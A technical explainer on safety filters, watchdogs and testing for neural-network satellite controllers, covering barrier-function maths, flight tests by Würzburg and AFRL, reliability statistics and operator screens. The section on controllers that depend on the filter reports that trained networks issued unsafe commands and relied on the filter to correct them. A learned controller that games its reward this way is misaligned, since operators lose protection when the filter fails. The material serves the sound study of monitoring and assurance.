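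The filter can monitor the limits explicitly or implicitly. Explicit monitoring uses a formula for the safe set that engineers worked out beforehand, so the check takes little computing. For a complicated satellite, such a formula is hard to find and may exclude many safe states. Implicit monitoring simulates what would happen if the backup controller took over after the proposed command. The filter allows the command only if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends somewhere known to be safe. Near another satellite, the safe place could be an ellipse around it, twice as long in the direction of the orbit as it is high, that a spacecraft can follow without using fuel. The further ahead the filter simulates, the more an error in the model or the sensors affects the result.

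A designer's choice may also depend on who built the controller. If a supplier's software accepts only waypoints (target positions or attitudes), the filter can change the waypoints but not the thrust. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues warn that such filters tend to intervene unnecessarily and cannot directly enforce limits on speed or turning force.

### The mathematics of a filter

Let x be the satellite's state, a list of numbers such as its position and speed, and let u be the command, such as the thrust in each direction. The model of the satellite's motion is

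dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u

where dx/dt is the rate at which the state changes, f(x) is the change that would occur without any command, and g(x) describes how strongly each part of the command affects each part of the state.

Engineers write each limit as a function h(x) that gives the margin left before the satellite breaks it. The margin is positive inside the limit, zero on it and negative beyond it. With M limits, numbered i = 1 to M, the safe set C contains every state in which no margin is negative:

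C = {x : hᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}

To keep the satellite inside C, the filter accepts only commands that satisfy the barrier condition for every limit:

∇hᵢ(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α hᵢ(x) ≥ 0

∇hᵢ(x) lists how much the margin changes with each number in the state. The dot means multiplying each entry by the rate at which the corresponding number changes, then adding the results. This gives the rate at which the margin changes under command u. Engineers choose the barrier gain α, which is a positive number. Under the condition, a margin may shrink no faster than α times its current size. With α = 0.01 per second, it can lose at most 1 per cent of its current value each second. As the margin approaches zero, the permitted loss does too, so in the model the margin never becomes negative.

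Among the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller wanted:

u_act = the u in U that minimises ‖u − u_des‖², subject to the barrier condition for every i

The controller's desired command is u_des, the command sent to the thrusters is u_act, and U is the set of commands the thrusters can carry out. The expression ‖u − u_des‖² is the squared distance between a command u and u_des, which is the sum of the squared differences in each direction. If u_des is already safe, this distance is zero and the command passes unchanged.

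The guarantee also requires that, for every state in C, at least one command in U satisfies all the conditions. The limits alone do not ensure this, so engineers may have to shrink the safe set until it is true.

### An example: slowing down before docking

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) used a speed limit that tightens as one spacecraft approaches another. Slightly rounded, the limit is 0.2 m/s plus 0.002 m/s for each metre between them, which gives 0.4 m/s at 100 m, 0.24 m/s at 20 m and 0.2 m/s at contact.

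The margin is h = 0.2 + 0.002d − v. The distance shrinks by v metres each second, which lowers the limit by 0.002v, and a closing acceleration a uses up a further a. The margin therefore changes at a rate of −0.002v − a. Putting this into the barrier condition gives

a ≤ αh − 0.002v

At 100 m and 0.3 m/s, the margin is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.1 m/s. With a gain of 0.01 per second, the closing acceleration may be at most 0.001 − 0.0006 = 0.0004 m/s². If the controller commands 0.002 m/s², the filter cuts it to 0.0004, but it leaves a command of 0.0003 unchanged. At 0.4 m/s the margin is zero and the acceleration may be at most −0.0008 m/s², so the craft must brake. At this distance it must start braking above 0.33 m/s, before it reaches the limit, because the limit falls as it gets closer.

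The gain determines how early the filter steps in. With a gain of 0.05, the craft at 0.3 m/s could accelerate at up to 0.0044 m/s², so the filter would allow the requested 0.002 m/s². A switching filter would also allow it at first. The craft would accelerate for about 37 seconds until it reached the limit at 87 m and 0.375 m/s, and then the backup controller would brake it. The optimising filter with the lower gain keeps the craft further from the limit.

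The thrusters also have to be strong enough to slow the craft as quickly as the speed limit falls. Following the limit down from 0.4 m/s at 100 m requires braking at 0.0008 m/s². If the thrusters could brake at only 0.0005 m/s², engineers would have to set a lower limit at that distance.

This example leaves out relative orbital forces, which make two nearby objects in orbit drift relative to each other. Under the equations that Hamilton and colleagues used, a craft 100 m directly above or below its target accelerates away from it at about 0.0003 m/s², nearly as much as the 0.0004 m/s² that the filter permits. A real filter therefore includes these forces in f(x).

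### The limits in STARS

The STARS team based its constraints on an analysis of what could go wrong when one satellite manoeuvres near another, and reports enforcing 14 constraints at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe 11 kinds of constraint.

Five of the limits govern movement. The satellite must not collide with its target or with other inspecting satellites, must slow down as it gets closer, must not stray too far, and must keep below a maximum speed. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the collision limit as ‖p‖ − (r₁ + r₂) ≥ 0, where p is the satellite's position relative to its target, ‖p‖ is the distance between them, and r₁ and r₂ are the radii of imaginary spheres around the satellite and the target. The fifth limit, passive safety, requires that if the thrusters fail, the satellite's natural motion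 will not carry it into the target for a long time afterwards.

Three more limits concern the satellite's attitude. It may not point sensitive instruments at the Sun or turn too fast, and it must face the right way to communicate with a ground station. The last three limits protect its resources by keeping temperatures within range, the battery charged and total fuel use below a maximum. The team could not express the fuel limit as a barrier function, so it used a switch instead.

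European researchers have derived a similar list of limits from ESA's guidelines for close operations. *Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) simulates a spacecraft with a robotic arm capturing a tumbling satellite. The limits include a cone-shaped approach corridor and the range of the arm's joints. Because moving one part disturbs the others, separate filters for the spacecraft's movement, attitude and arm run in that order, and each takes account of the commands that the earlier ones have approved. Simulations at various tumbling rates supported the design.

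The overlap between these lists is encouraging, but most of the evidence that such filters work on satellites comes from simulations and laboratories. The STARS team flew drones indoors along simulated orbital paths, and the filter kept them within its limits despite disturbances. The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit research centre, described an in-orbit test of a neural-network attitude controller in 2026, but left a full analysis of the filter's performance to later work.

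### Controllers that come to depend on the filter

Engineers can also run the filter while they train a neural network. In reinforcement learning, a network tries actions in a simulation, and training adjusts the network to increase a numerical reward. A filter keeps those trials safe, but the network may come to depend on it. For instance, a network that always accelerates too hard can still dock if the filter keeps reducing the acceleration it commands, and the reward does not penalize the original commands.

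Hamilton and colleagues tested this by training 880 networks, ten for each combination of settings, on a balancing task and on docking in two and three dimensions. They ran each trained network 100 times, then repeated the runs with the filter off. In some combinations, the network lost 0.001 of reward at each step in which the filter intervened, compared with the reward of 1 for a successful docking. The table shows how often networks docked after training with a switching filter that simulated its backup controller.

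| Docking task | Penalty for interventions in training | Docked with filter on | Docked with filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The unpenalised networks in two dimensions clearly depended on the filter. The penalty reduced this dependence but did not remove it, and in three dimensions the penalised networks did as well without the filter as with it. A network can also depend on the filter even if its success rate barely changes without it. In two dimensions, unpenalised networks docked 85 per cent of the time with a filter based on an explicit formula and 83 per cent without it, but without it they broke a limit in an average of 155 of about 230 steps per run. Penalised networks did so in about one step out of 565.

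According to the later STARS summary, networks will become dependent on the filter unless the reward discourages it. The experiments support only the weaker claim that this sometimes happens. Hamilton and colleagues found that whether a network came to rely on the filter depended partly on the random numbers used to start its training, and they did not test penalties of different sizes. Most of these results come from one training method, because the other struggled to learn docking at all.

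Training without the filter can also work. Networks trained without it but penalized for breaking limits were consistently among the best. Breaking a limit in simulation does no harm, so an owner can train this way and add the filter for flight. However, *Learning When to Act* (2026), which covers a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and a quadcopter, reports that controllers got worse when the researchers removed both the filter and its penalty from training. Because they removed both at once, the result does not show which one mattered.

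A network's dependence on its filter matters most when the filter fails or an operator switches it off, because the network then flies unsafely and without protection. Owners can check for dependence by testing each network on the ground without its filter and counting broken limits as well as successful missions.

### How a filter can fail

A filter is only as accurate as its estimate of the satellite's state. When DART hit its target, its software calculated that the target was 130 m away and that DART was backing away at 0.3 m/s. With those estimates, the speed limit in the example leaves a margin of 0.76 m/s, so the filter would have allowed DART to accelerate towards the target. DART was actually approaching at 1.5 m/s at a distance of zero, 1.3 m/s over the limit. A filter protects against this only if it gets its state from sensors that do not share the controller's errors, and checks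 for missing, outdated or implausible readings. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed. A satellite close to another object may need a different response, such as a retreat that does not use the faulty sensor.

Errors in the model are just as serious. Hitomi's thruster settings had the wrong signs, so firings meant to slow its spin sped it up. A filter that used the same settings to predict the effect of each firing would have approved them. Smaller errors can have milder effects. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 tests of a filter on a modified F-16, over five flights, in which a pilot deliberately tried to break limits on altitude, airspace and acceleration. The filter, which blended the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, held the altitude and airspace limits. The measured acceleration slightly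 exceeded its limit at times because the model simplified how the aircraft responds to commands. Designers can add a buffer or require the barrier condition to hold for every disturbance up to a chosen size, but both further restrict what the controller can do.

People can also set the wrong limits. If someone entered 0.02 instead of 0.002 in the docking example, the filter would enforce a speed limit of 2.2 m/s at 100 m instead of 0.4 m/s. STARS lets operators change limits, rank them and turn them off, which is useful when a mission changes, but a changed limit needs as much checking as a changed thruster setting.

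Limits may conflict. Turning an instrument away from the Sun may turn the antenna away from the ground station, and braking to avoid a collision may use more fuel than the limit allows. The optimisation may then have no solution, so designers need a backup controller and a ranking of the limits. They can treat some limits as hard, which the satellite may never break, and others as soft, which it may break when it has no alternative. One approach handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would. An aircraft about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace would pull up first and might cross the boundary. A filter that considers both limits together can keep the aircraft within them if a safe path exists, but it takes more work to develop.

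Hazards that nobody wrote down are the hardest to deal with. In some of the F-16 tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, and Singletary and colleagues suggested adding limits on the angles at which it flies. In the docking example, braking thrusters fire towards the target, and the speed limit does not stop their exhaust from damaging the target's solar panels. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues also ask who checks the filter, since it is software that can have faults. Advocates of switching designs answer that simple switching logic and a planned backup are easier to verify. That is a good argument about the filter's code, but it does not apply to the list of limits.

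### What operators still have to trust

An operator with a working filter needs to trust only the filter and its sensors, model and limits to avoid collisions. The operator must still trust the controller to carry out the mission, because a controller that parks at a safe distance and never docks wastes the mission without breaking any limit on speed or distance. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues therefore describe run time assurance as a way to increase confidence in safety, not as a substitute for some confidence in the controller.

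The filter changes how accurate the controller needs to be. In the earlier example with invented prices, a mistake in a manoeuvre cost $100,000. The software was right 80 per cent of the time and the operator 95 per cent, so the operator was the cheaper choice even though each review cost $100. Suppose a filter turns every dangerous mistake, by the software or the operator, into a failed attempt that costs $500. The average cost per decision is then $100 for the software and $125 for the operator, so the owner can leave the decision to the software. If the filter misses one mistake in a hundred, the averages rise to about $300 and $175, and the operator is cheaper again. An owner who gives a weak controller more authority because of a filter therefore needs very good evidence about how often the filter misses mistakes.

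Operators also have to find the filter tolerable, or they will turn it off. The designers of Auto GCAS put doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. In 1995 they asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to set how late the system should act. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Being able to switch it off was important to pilots' trust, and test pilots trusted the system more when they knew it was 98 per cent reliable.

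Unlike a pilot, a satellite operator cannot feel an unnecessary intervention and may not learn of it until the next ground pass. The satellite therefore has to record each intervention, including the command the controller proposed, the command the filter sent and the limit involved. Frequent interventions may mean that the controller is poor, a limit is too strict, or the filter has a faulty sensor. An operator needs to know the cause before changing a limit, because relaxing it would be the wrong response to a poor controller.

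## How autonomy is tested before it is trusted

A satellite owner needs evidence that a controller and its safety filter work before giving them authority. Flight provides the most convincing evidence, but owners hesitate to fly unproven software. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues call this the trust gap: people do not trust autonomous systems enough to test them much, and the lack of testing keeps trust low. Engineers narrow the gap by testing in steps, from simulation to orbit, and by choosing flight tests in which a failure would have minor consequences.

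### Why the gap is wide in space

Laboratories on Earth cannot fully reproduce weightlessness, radiation and the other conditions of orbit. Tests in orbit are expensive, and a collision could leave debris that endangers other satellites, so few owners will fly a prototype just to learn from it.

*Recommendations to Advance Space Trusted Autonomy*, by Jones, Stafford and colleagues, reports gaps identified by specialists from NASA, the US Air Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. The specialists found it hard to predict how long and how rigorously an autonomous system must be tested, and they lacked established measures for judging software whose decisions involve chance. Operators also adopted new autonomy slowly or not at all, partly because there is no agreed process for building trust in a system after a successful demonstration. Fifteen experts then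 scored these gaps. Most thought that significant funding could settle how much testing is needed, but they more often said that money alone would not solve slow adoption. Jones and colleagues recommended building a safe environment for testing future systems.

Owners can also test autonomy on a satellite that has already done its main job, when they have less to lose. The team running ASTERIA, a small space telescope in Earth orbit, used its extended mission to try flexible task lists in place of timed commands, and to work out the telescope's orbit without GPS.

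Attitude control is another common starting point, because operators can usually recover a satellite that points the wrong way.

### One scale for the technology and one for trust

NASA has long rated technology from 1, a basic principle, to 9, proven in successful missions. In 2022 Hobbs and colleagues adapted this scale to autonomy and added a separate one for trust. They called the pair the Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels, or STAR Levels. The technology scale combines four things: how far tests have shown that the autonomy works, how realistic the test setting was, how finished the software is, and how well operators and software work together. The trust scale records who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable, and under what conditions. In outline, the levels are:

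| Level | Technology | Who must be satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An idea for using autonomy, with no code | The designer, with the concept |
| 2 | Research code and simplified simulations | The designer, who must also understand the performance |
| 3 | Early prototypes that perform their basic functions in simulation | A tester |
| 4 | A full prototype in simulation, with enough scenarios to characterise its reliability | A tester, across varied conditions, including some that could cause errors |
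| 5 | Real-time tests with highly realistic inputs, for example on drones | An operator, in simulation |
| 6 | Flight-standard code, qualified on relevant computers | An operator, in a relevant environment |
| 7 | A prototype in orbit or in a close equivalent | An operator, in the operational environment |
| 8 | The finished system, after all formal tests, including stress tests | An operator, across varied conditions, including some known to cause errors |
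| 9 | Success in the missions of several programmes | The whole community of operators |

Operators do not have to be satisfied until trust level 5, though Hobbs and colleagues want designers to consult them from the start. The change in who must be satisfied matters because a designer risks a reputation, while an operator is accountable for the mission.

The two ratings should rise together. High trust in immature technology is overconfidence, and low trust in mature technology is underconfidence. DART's team was overconfident in giving it full authority over a rendezvous despite poor testing. *A Method for Lunar Surface Autonomy Certification* (2025), which applies the STAR Levels to construction on the Moon, describes underconfidence mainly as a waste of resources. Near Earth it can also be dangerous, because an operator who switches off a good collision-avoidance function may not react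 in time to the next warning.

The trust scale measures people's satisfaction, so a poor controller can score well if the tests are easy. Hobbs and colleagues guard against this at levels 4 and 8 by requiring tests under conditions that could cause errors, but they do not say how many conditions to test or how many errors are acceptable. Level 9 requires universal acceptance, so a single sceptical operator could in principle block it. They present the levels as a starting point for discussion, and the details need work. For example, the software description for technology level 7 repeats the phrase "early prototypes" from level 3, although level 6 already requires flight-standard code.

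### From simulation to flight hardware

Engineers have often tested satellite software by feeding it prepared data and checking that the code runs correctly on the flight computer. This does not show how well an autonomous controller behaves, because its decisions affect later sensor readings. If the controller turns the satellite too far, the next reading should show the error, but prepared data stays the same. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues therefore recommend closed-loop tests, in which a simulator calculates the effect of every command and sends the controller new readings.

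The cheapest closed-loop tests run entirely in simulation. Engineers start with textbook equations of motion, which a computer can solve fast enough for thousands of trials, and then use a more detailed model of the particular satellite that includes effects such as wheels reaching their maximum speed. Random trials may miss rare failures, so engineers also search for them. *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (2020) describes a method in which a learning program controls the disturbances in the simulation and is rewarded for finding the most likely sequence that makes the controller fail. This search can show how a controller fails but not how often, because it deliberately seeks disturbances that cause failure.

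Next, engineers run the controller on the same type of processor the satellite uses, still connected to a simulator. This can reveal software that runs too slowly or commands that arrive in the wrong format. Timing tests also have to include unsafe commands. The US Air Force's STARS project found that its safety filters needed less computing time when the controller's proposed commands were already safe, so testing with only safe commands would underestimate the filter's longest delay.

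Hardware tests use real equipment, such as the reaction wheels and the circuit board that controls attitude, while a computer simulates the rest of the satellite. Engineers can also introduce faults on purpose, for example by sending readings from a faulty sensor to the controller.

In emulation, robots physically imitate the satellite's motion. A mock satellite may turn on a nearly frictionless air bearing, or robotic arms and drones may follow a simulated orbit on a smaller scale. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones to test neural networks trained to inspect another spacecraft. Scaling magnifies errors, so if one metre in the laboratory stands for 1,000 metres in orbit, a drone that strays by 2 centimetres gives the controller a position error of 20 metres. A controller that copes with such errors is probably robust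 to noise, though laboratory disturbances, such as air currents, differ from those in orbit. Emulation is most useful for testing cameras and contact between spacecraft, which are difficult to simulate.

A test can reveal faults only in the parts it represents realistically. DART's simulations assumed a perfect GPS receiver, so more runs would not have exposed the fault that ruined the mission.

### Practising in orbit without the risk

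Once software is in orbit, engineers can run it in shadow mode, as AstroForge plans to do, so that it records decisions without carrying them out. They can then compare those decisions with what people did and with what turned out to be right. The program could still interfere with other software on the same computer or corrupt its data, but Hobbs and colleagues consider ordinary good engineering enough to control this risk.

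Shadow mode tests single decisions better than sequences of them. If an orbit-keeping program recommends a burn at 10:00 and the operators decide to wait, the program may recommend the same burn again at 11:00 because the orbit is still uncorrected. The log shows how often the program and the operators agreed, but not where the satellite would have gone if the program had been controlling it. Shadow mode is a good way to count a safety filter's unnecessary interventions, but it cannot show whether a necessary one would have worked.

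Engineers can test whole sequences by having a real satellite approach a simulated one, so a mistake cannot cause a collision. Hobbs and colleagues borrow this method from drone testing. Later, two real satellites can fly 50 kilometres apart while their software receives positions that place them 1 kilometre apart. This test includes real thrusters, delays and orbital forces, but the cameras do not see a target at close range and no exhaust hits it. Hobbs and colleagues would therefore follow these tests with a real approach in stages, in which the satellite first calculates what it would do and requests permission for each phase. After docking, it would back away and repeat the approach from other angles and in different light.

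A recent commercial test used one real satellite and five simulated ones. Shield AI (2026), a US defence company, reported in August that its Hivemind software had run on the real satellite, which was owned by NOVI Space and led the group. Hivemind balanced taking pictures against battery charge, pointing and the health of the satellites. Software from another company, Sedaro, checked each proposed command against a model of the spacecraft before it ran. The real satellite carried out 189 approved commands in 24 hours. To prepare, Sedaro had used a processor on a NOVI satellite to run 150 simulations of that satellite's subsystems.

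The test shows that this arrangement can run for a day on a satellite that was not designed for autonomy. It is weaker evidence that Hivemind makes good decisions, because the companies did not report how many commands the checking software rejected or how well people would have done the same work.

### Würzburg's neural network

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural-network attitude controller that the University of Würzburg in Germany flew in 2025 on InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite. The team trained the network entirely in simulation, using reinforcement learning, to command the satellite's three reaction wheels once a second. They varied the simulated conditions, for example by changing the satellite's resistance to turning by up to 15 per cent, so that the network would not depend on an exact model.

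A failure would have done little harm, because a separate program, the Safety Cage, would have switched off the network if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees a second or broke other limits. The satellite would then have drifted safely, because its solar panels could generate enough power even while it tumbled. On 30 October 2025, during a ground pass, the network turned the satellite to its target in 114 seconds and held it within one degree for more than four and a half minutes, until the recorded test ended.

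Further tests in December revealed problems missing from the simulation. After switching on, a wheel could take up to about 20 seconds to respond to commands. At low speeds the wheels sometimes failed to respond, and their measured speeds could jump by more than 150 revolutions a minute. The team had also planned to cancel the satellite's own magnetism with two sets of coils but could use only one. The network worked despite these problems, without retraining. The simulation predicted its final accuracy well but greatly underestimated how long it would take to settle. In seven repeated turns it took 66 seconds on average, compared with 34 seconds in simulations of the same turns. Once settled, it stayed within a degree in both.

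InnoCube's standard controller reached the same one-degree target in only three of seven such turns. The comparison is weak because engineers had designed that controller for a mission that needed accuracy of only 17 degrees and had not tuned it further. The accuracy figures also come from gyroscopes alone, so they would not reveal slow gyroscope drift. The Safety Cage never had to intervene, which is a good sign for the network but leaves the cage's response untested in orbit.

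### The US Air Force's neural network

The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2026) announced on 28 July that a neural network had controlled a small satellite's orientation for part of one orbit without human intervention. In October, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues published a detailed account of what is almost certainly the same flight. Neither document mentions the other, but both describe a network trained by reinforcement learning and sent, along with a watchdog and safety filters, to a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard units. The October paper also traces the network to AFRL's research.

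This network worked at a higher level than Würzburg's, choosing target attitudes and leaving the satellite's ordinary control system to turn the satellite to them. The network had to keep a sensor pointing within 30 degrees of a chosen direction but at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The Sun's direction relative to the satellite changed during the orbit, so the network had to balance the two requirements.

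The engineers ran thousands of tests in a simple simulation, including searches for failures, and then used a more detailed model. Next, they ran ten tests on the flight processor and eight with a copy of the satellite's attitude-control board. They skipped emulation with robots, mainly because the experiment did not involve cameras or other sensing. The processor tests showed that the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between turns and that the software miscalculated the target attitudes. The engineers corrected both problems before the flight.

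In orbit, the satellite kept its sensor away from the Sun as intended. The simulations and hardware tests matched its attitude to within about 5 degrees for most of the flight, with the largest differences while it settled after big turns. This is good evidence that the simulators could reproduce the flight, but the engineers made the comparison afterward, using the satellite's real starting position and motion. They could not have known these precisely days ahead, so such tests can only show trends and the range of likely results before a flight.

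### What the watchdog saw

The flight also tested a watchdog called BetterNet, which estimates whether the network is about to perform badly. Using simulated runs, the engineers fitted a statistical model that predicts the chance of meeting both the pointing and Sun requirements from the intermediate values the network computes between its input and output. The watchdog also calculates an outlier score, which rises when the situation differs from the simulations and the forecast becomes less reliable.

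At about 900 seconds, the watchdog's forecast of performance began to fall clearly. At about 1,250 seconds, the satellite stopped meeting its pointing requirement because it was turning away from the Sun. A warning of nearly six minutes would rarely be enough for an operator, who is usually out of contact with a satellite in low orbit, but it would be plenty for onboard software to switch to another controller. The outlier score correctly stayed low, since the simulations had included similar situations.

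This result is encouraging, but the case was fairly easy. When the Sun is within 15 degrees of the chosen direction, no attitude can be both within 30 degrees of that direction and more than 45 degrees from the Sun. Operators can calculate such conflicts in advance from the orbit. A failure that nobody could calculate, such as a sticking wheel, would be a harder test. One correct warning is also little evidence of how often false alarms occur, and they can outnumber correct warnings when failures are rare.

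According to AFRL, both the watchdog and the filters ran in shadow mode, recording how they would have responded without being able to correct the network. The network's good behaviour therefore did not depend on them, and the flight gives more reason to trust the network than to trust its safeguards.

Infobae, an Argentine news site, overstated the novelty of AFRL's flight by describing it as the first time an AI system had taken direct control of an essential function on a spacecraft. Würzburg's network had done this about nine months before AFRL's announcement, and Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues cite it as an earlier example. Würzburg's network was itself the first only among controllers of its kind. Remote Agent, an AI program, had already run NASA's Deep Space One probe, launched in 1998, without human supervision in trials of 18 and 6 hours.

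### What a few flawless tests prove

Even if all eight hardware tests had gone perfectly and were independent, engineers could only have ruled out failure rates above about 31 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. A controller that fails a proportion p of tests has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing n in a row. At a failure rate of 31 per cent, the chance of passing all eight is 0.69⁸, or about 5 per cent. At 25 per cent, the chance is about 10 per cent, which is too high to rule out that rate with the same confidence.

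*Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes this as a well-established way to plan reliability tests. The highest failure rate that n flawless tests leave possible, at 95 per cent confidence, is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Flawless independent tests | Highest failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
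| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

A system must pass about −ln(α)/p tests without failure to show that its failure rate is below p, where α is 0.05 for 95 per cent confidence. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies this formula to self-driving cars. It estimates that human drivers cause at most one fatal accident in 250 million kilometres, so a car would need to drive about 750 million kilometres without one to show that it is as safe. Showing that a satellite fails a test less than once in 10,000 attempts would take about 30,000 flawless tests. One satellite repeating the test every orbit, about 15 times a day, would need five and a half years to complete them, while a thousand satellites would need two days.

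The fleet's tests would not be independent, however. If every satellite ran the same software under the same solar storm, a thousand results might be little better evidence than one. Würzburg's 13 scheduled turns are not independent either, since they came from one satellite in two sessions two days apart. Even if they were, the failure rate could still be as high as 21 per cent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) covers correlated tests and finds that each additional failure greatly increases the number of runs needed. By the ordinary calculation, a single failure raises the requirement from 30,000 runs to about 47,000.

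The AFRL project's ground tests are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The engineers were still correcting the software between tests, and a success by an old version does not test the new one. The thousands of simulations are evidence only about a satellite that behaves like the simulated one. For such a satellite, three thousand flawless runs could show a failure rate below 0.1 per cent.

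Engineers also have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. In the AFRL flight, the satellite missed its pointing requirement while correctly avoiding the Sun, which is a failure if the test counts missed targets but a success if it counts breaches of the Sun limit.

### Evidence that counting leaves out

Few people would insist on 30,000 flights before trusting a controller, and with good reason. Many faults appear every time the conditions are right. A single simulator run, for example, would very probably have exposed Hitomi's wrong thruster settings. A trained network also usually gives the same output for the same input, so eight varied tests of how its parts work together can reveal more than a thousand repetitions of one manoeuvre.

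*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that careful development and verification justify some confidence that software is free of faults, even before it has a record of successful use. Engineers can combine this confidence with test results. Suppose they are 90 per cent confident that the software has no faults, and that a faulty version would fail 31 per cent of the time. By Bayes' theorem, eight flawless tests cut the chance that the software is faulty from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. But if the fault would cause a failure only 1 per cent of the time, the same tests cut it only to about 9 per cent. A few tests are therefore good at ruling out faults that often cause failures, but nearly useless against faults that rarely do. The initial 90 per cent also needs support, ideally from how often similar software, checked in the same way, proved sound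 in use.

Limiting the consequences of failure reduces the evidence needed. A failure rate of 31 per cent may be acceptable when each failure loses ten minutes of pointing time, as with Würzburg's satellite, which could tumble safely. Accepting that rate before a docking would be reckless. Safeguards can also make demanding targets more practical. If a controller makes a dangerous mistake in no more than one attempt in 100, and a filter misses no more than one such mistake in 100, harm occurs in no more than one attempt in 10,000. Demonstrating each rate separately takes about 300 flawless tests, while demonstrating the combined rate directly would take about 30,000.

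This reduction in testing depends on the filter's misses being independent of the controller's mistakes, which is doubtful if both use the same sensor. Each of the filter's 300 tests must also be a situation in which it has to act. Neither Würzburg's flights nor AFRL's included one, so engineers would have to create them deliberately, as pilots did when they flew a modified F-16 at its limits.

Owners can also start with a small commitment and extend it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes how this works for airliners. The Airbus A320 family had by then made more than 62 million flights, but there might be only a thousand test flights before certification. Those flights and the evidence from development need only support confidence in the first six months of service by a small number of aircraft. Those months then provide the evidence for the next six,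 with a larger fleet. A satellite owner could similarly let new software control the pointing of one satellite for a month, then of ten satellites, and only later let it fire thrusters.

This approach works best when the software stays the same. Hobbs and colleagues summarise a readiness scale for machine learning in which any change to a system in service moves it back from level 9 to level 7. An owner who uploads a new controller every month never has more than a month of flight evidence for the current version, unless engineers can show which earlier results still apply.

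## What operators need to see and control

Once tested software is flying, operators have to judge it from what they see on their screens. A display for supervising an autonomous satellite should show what the satellite did, why it did it, and what it will do next. These correspond to the three levels of situation awareness, a concept the engineer Mica Endsley defined in 1988: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next.

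The loss of the Hitomi telescope shows why operators need to see the cause and likely consequences of a fault as well as its symptoms. Its telemetry was abnormal on three passes before the break-up. A better display would also have shown that the software was ignoring the star tracker and that the reaction wheels would reach their limit. Operators who knew this would have had a strong reason to act at the first pass.

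Operators need controls that let them act on what the system shows them. Researchers use "transparency" for how well a system lets people see what it is doing and why, and "directability" for people's ability to set policies that influence what it does during a mission.

### The STARS screen

The US Air Force's STARS project, which developed many of the safety filters described earlier, also designed a screen for supervising a satellite while a neural network flies it near another spacecraft. Hobbs and colleagues refined the design with members of the US Space Force.

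The operator first enters preferences, such as saving time or saving fuel. The screen then shows several predicted paths, each from a controller trained with different priorities. One controller might finish an inspection quickly while another uses less fuel. The operator picks a path or substitutes their own plan.

A neural network's decisions are hard to explain, but the predicted path partly makes up for this. An operator can see where the controller should take the satellite and check later whether it went there. However, the prediction is accurate only if the simulation is. Würzburg's satellite took about twice as long to settle as its simulation had predicted.

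A second window shows the limits that the safety filter enforces. Each limit has a tile, which the operator can drag up or down to change the limit's priority. Operators can also change a limit's value or switch it off. A help card explains how the filter enforces the limit, and a larger view shows it in context. For the battery, for example, the operator can type the minimum charge or drag a marker on a picture. Such pictures could help operators catch typing mistakes. In the earlier docking example, an operator who left out a zero when setting the speed limit would be more likely to notice the mistake in a drawing than in the number.

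The third view is a timeline of the filter's interventions, with the reason for each. In the team's example, the filter acted to keep a minimum distance from another spacecraft. The timeline explains the filter's actions but not the network's. If the network chooses a strange but safe manoeuvre, the filter allows it and the timeline adds no entry.

If the satellite still performs badly, the operator can override the network by sending scripted commands. For a satellite in low orbit, this works only during a pass or through a relay.

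Operators have more control over the safety limits than over the controller. The team had hoped to let them change the balance between goals, such as speed and fuel use, during flight, but the method was not mature enough to include. Once operators have chosen a controller, they have few ways to direct its individual actions. If they tried to steer it by tightening a safety limit, the filter would intervene for reasons unrelated to safety, and the timeline would become harder to interpret.

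Some evidence supports giving operators more control over a controller's behaviour. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of research on people working with AI, describes work in which people who could correct a machine's policy performed better and had less workload than people who controlled everything by hand. It also cites a warning that people may become less able to detect and handle failures as autonomy increases.

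The STARS screens published in 2025 were mock-ups, and the team had not tested whether they improve operators' situation awareness or help them calibrate trust. Researchers have tested similar choices with other vehicles. The review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes six studies in which people responded to a machine's proposals. In one, participants compared two plans for sending an unmanned vehicle to search an area, using its travel time, search time and fuel consumption. In another, participants looked for places where a drone's plan broke its rules. The second task would be a good test of the STARS screens, because operators need to recognise a bad path as well as choose among good ones.

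### What Space Force operators asked for

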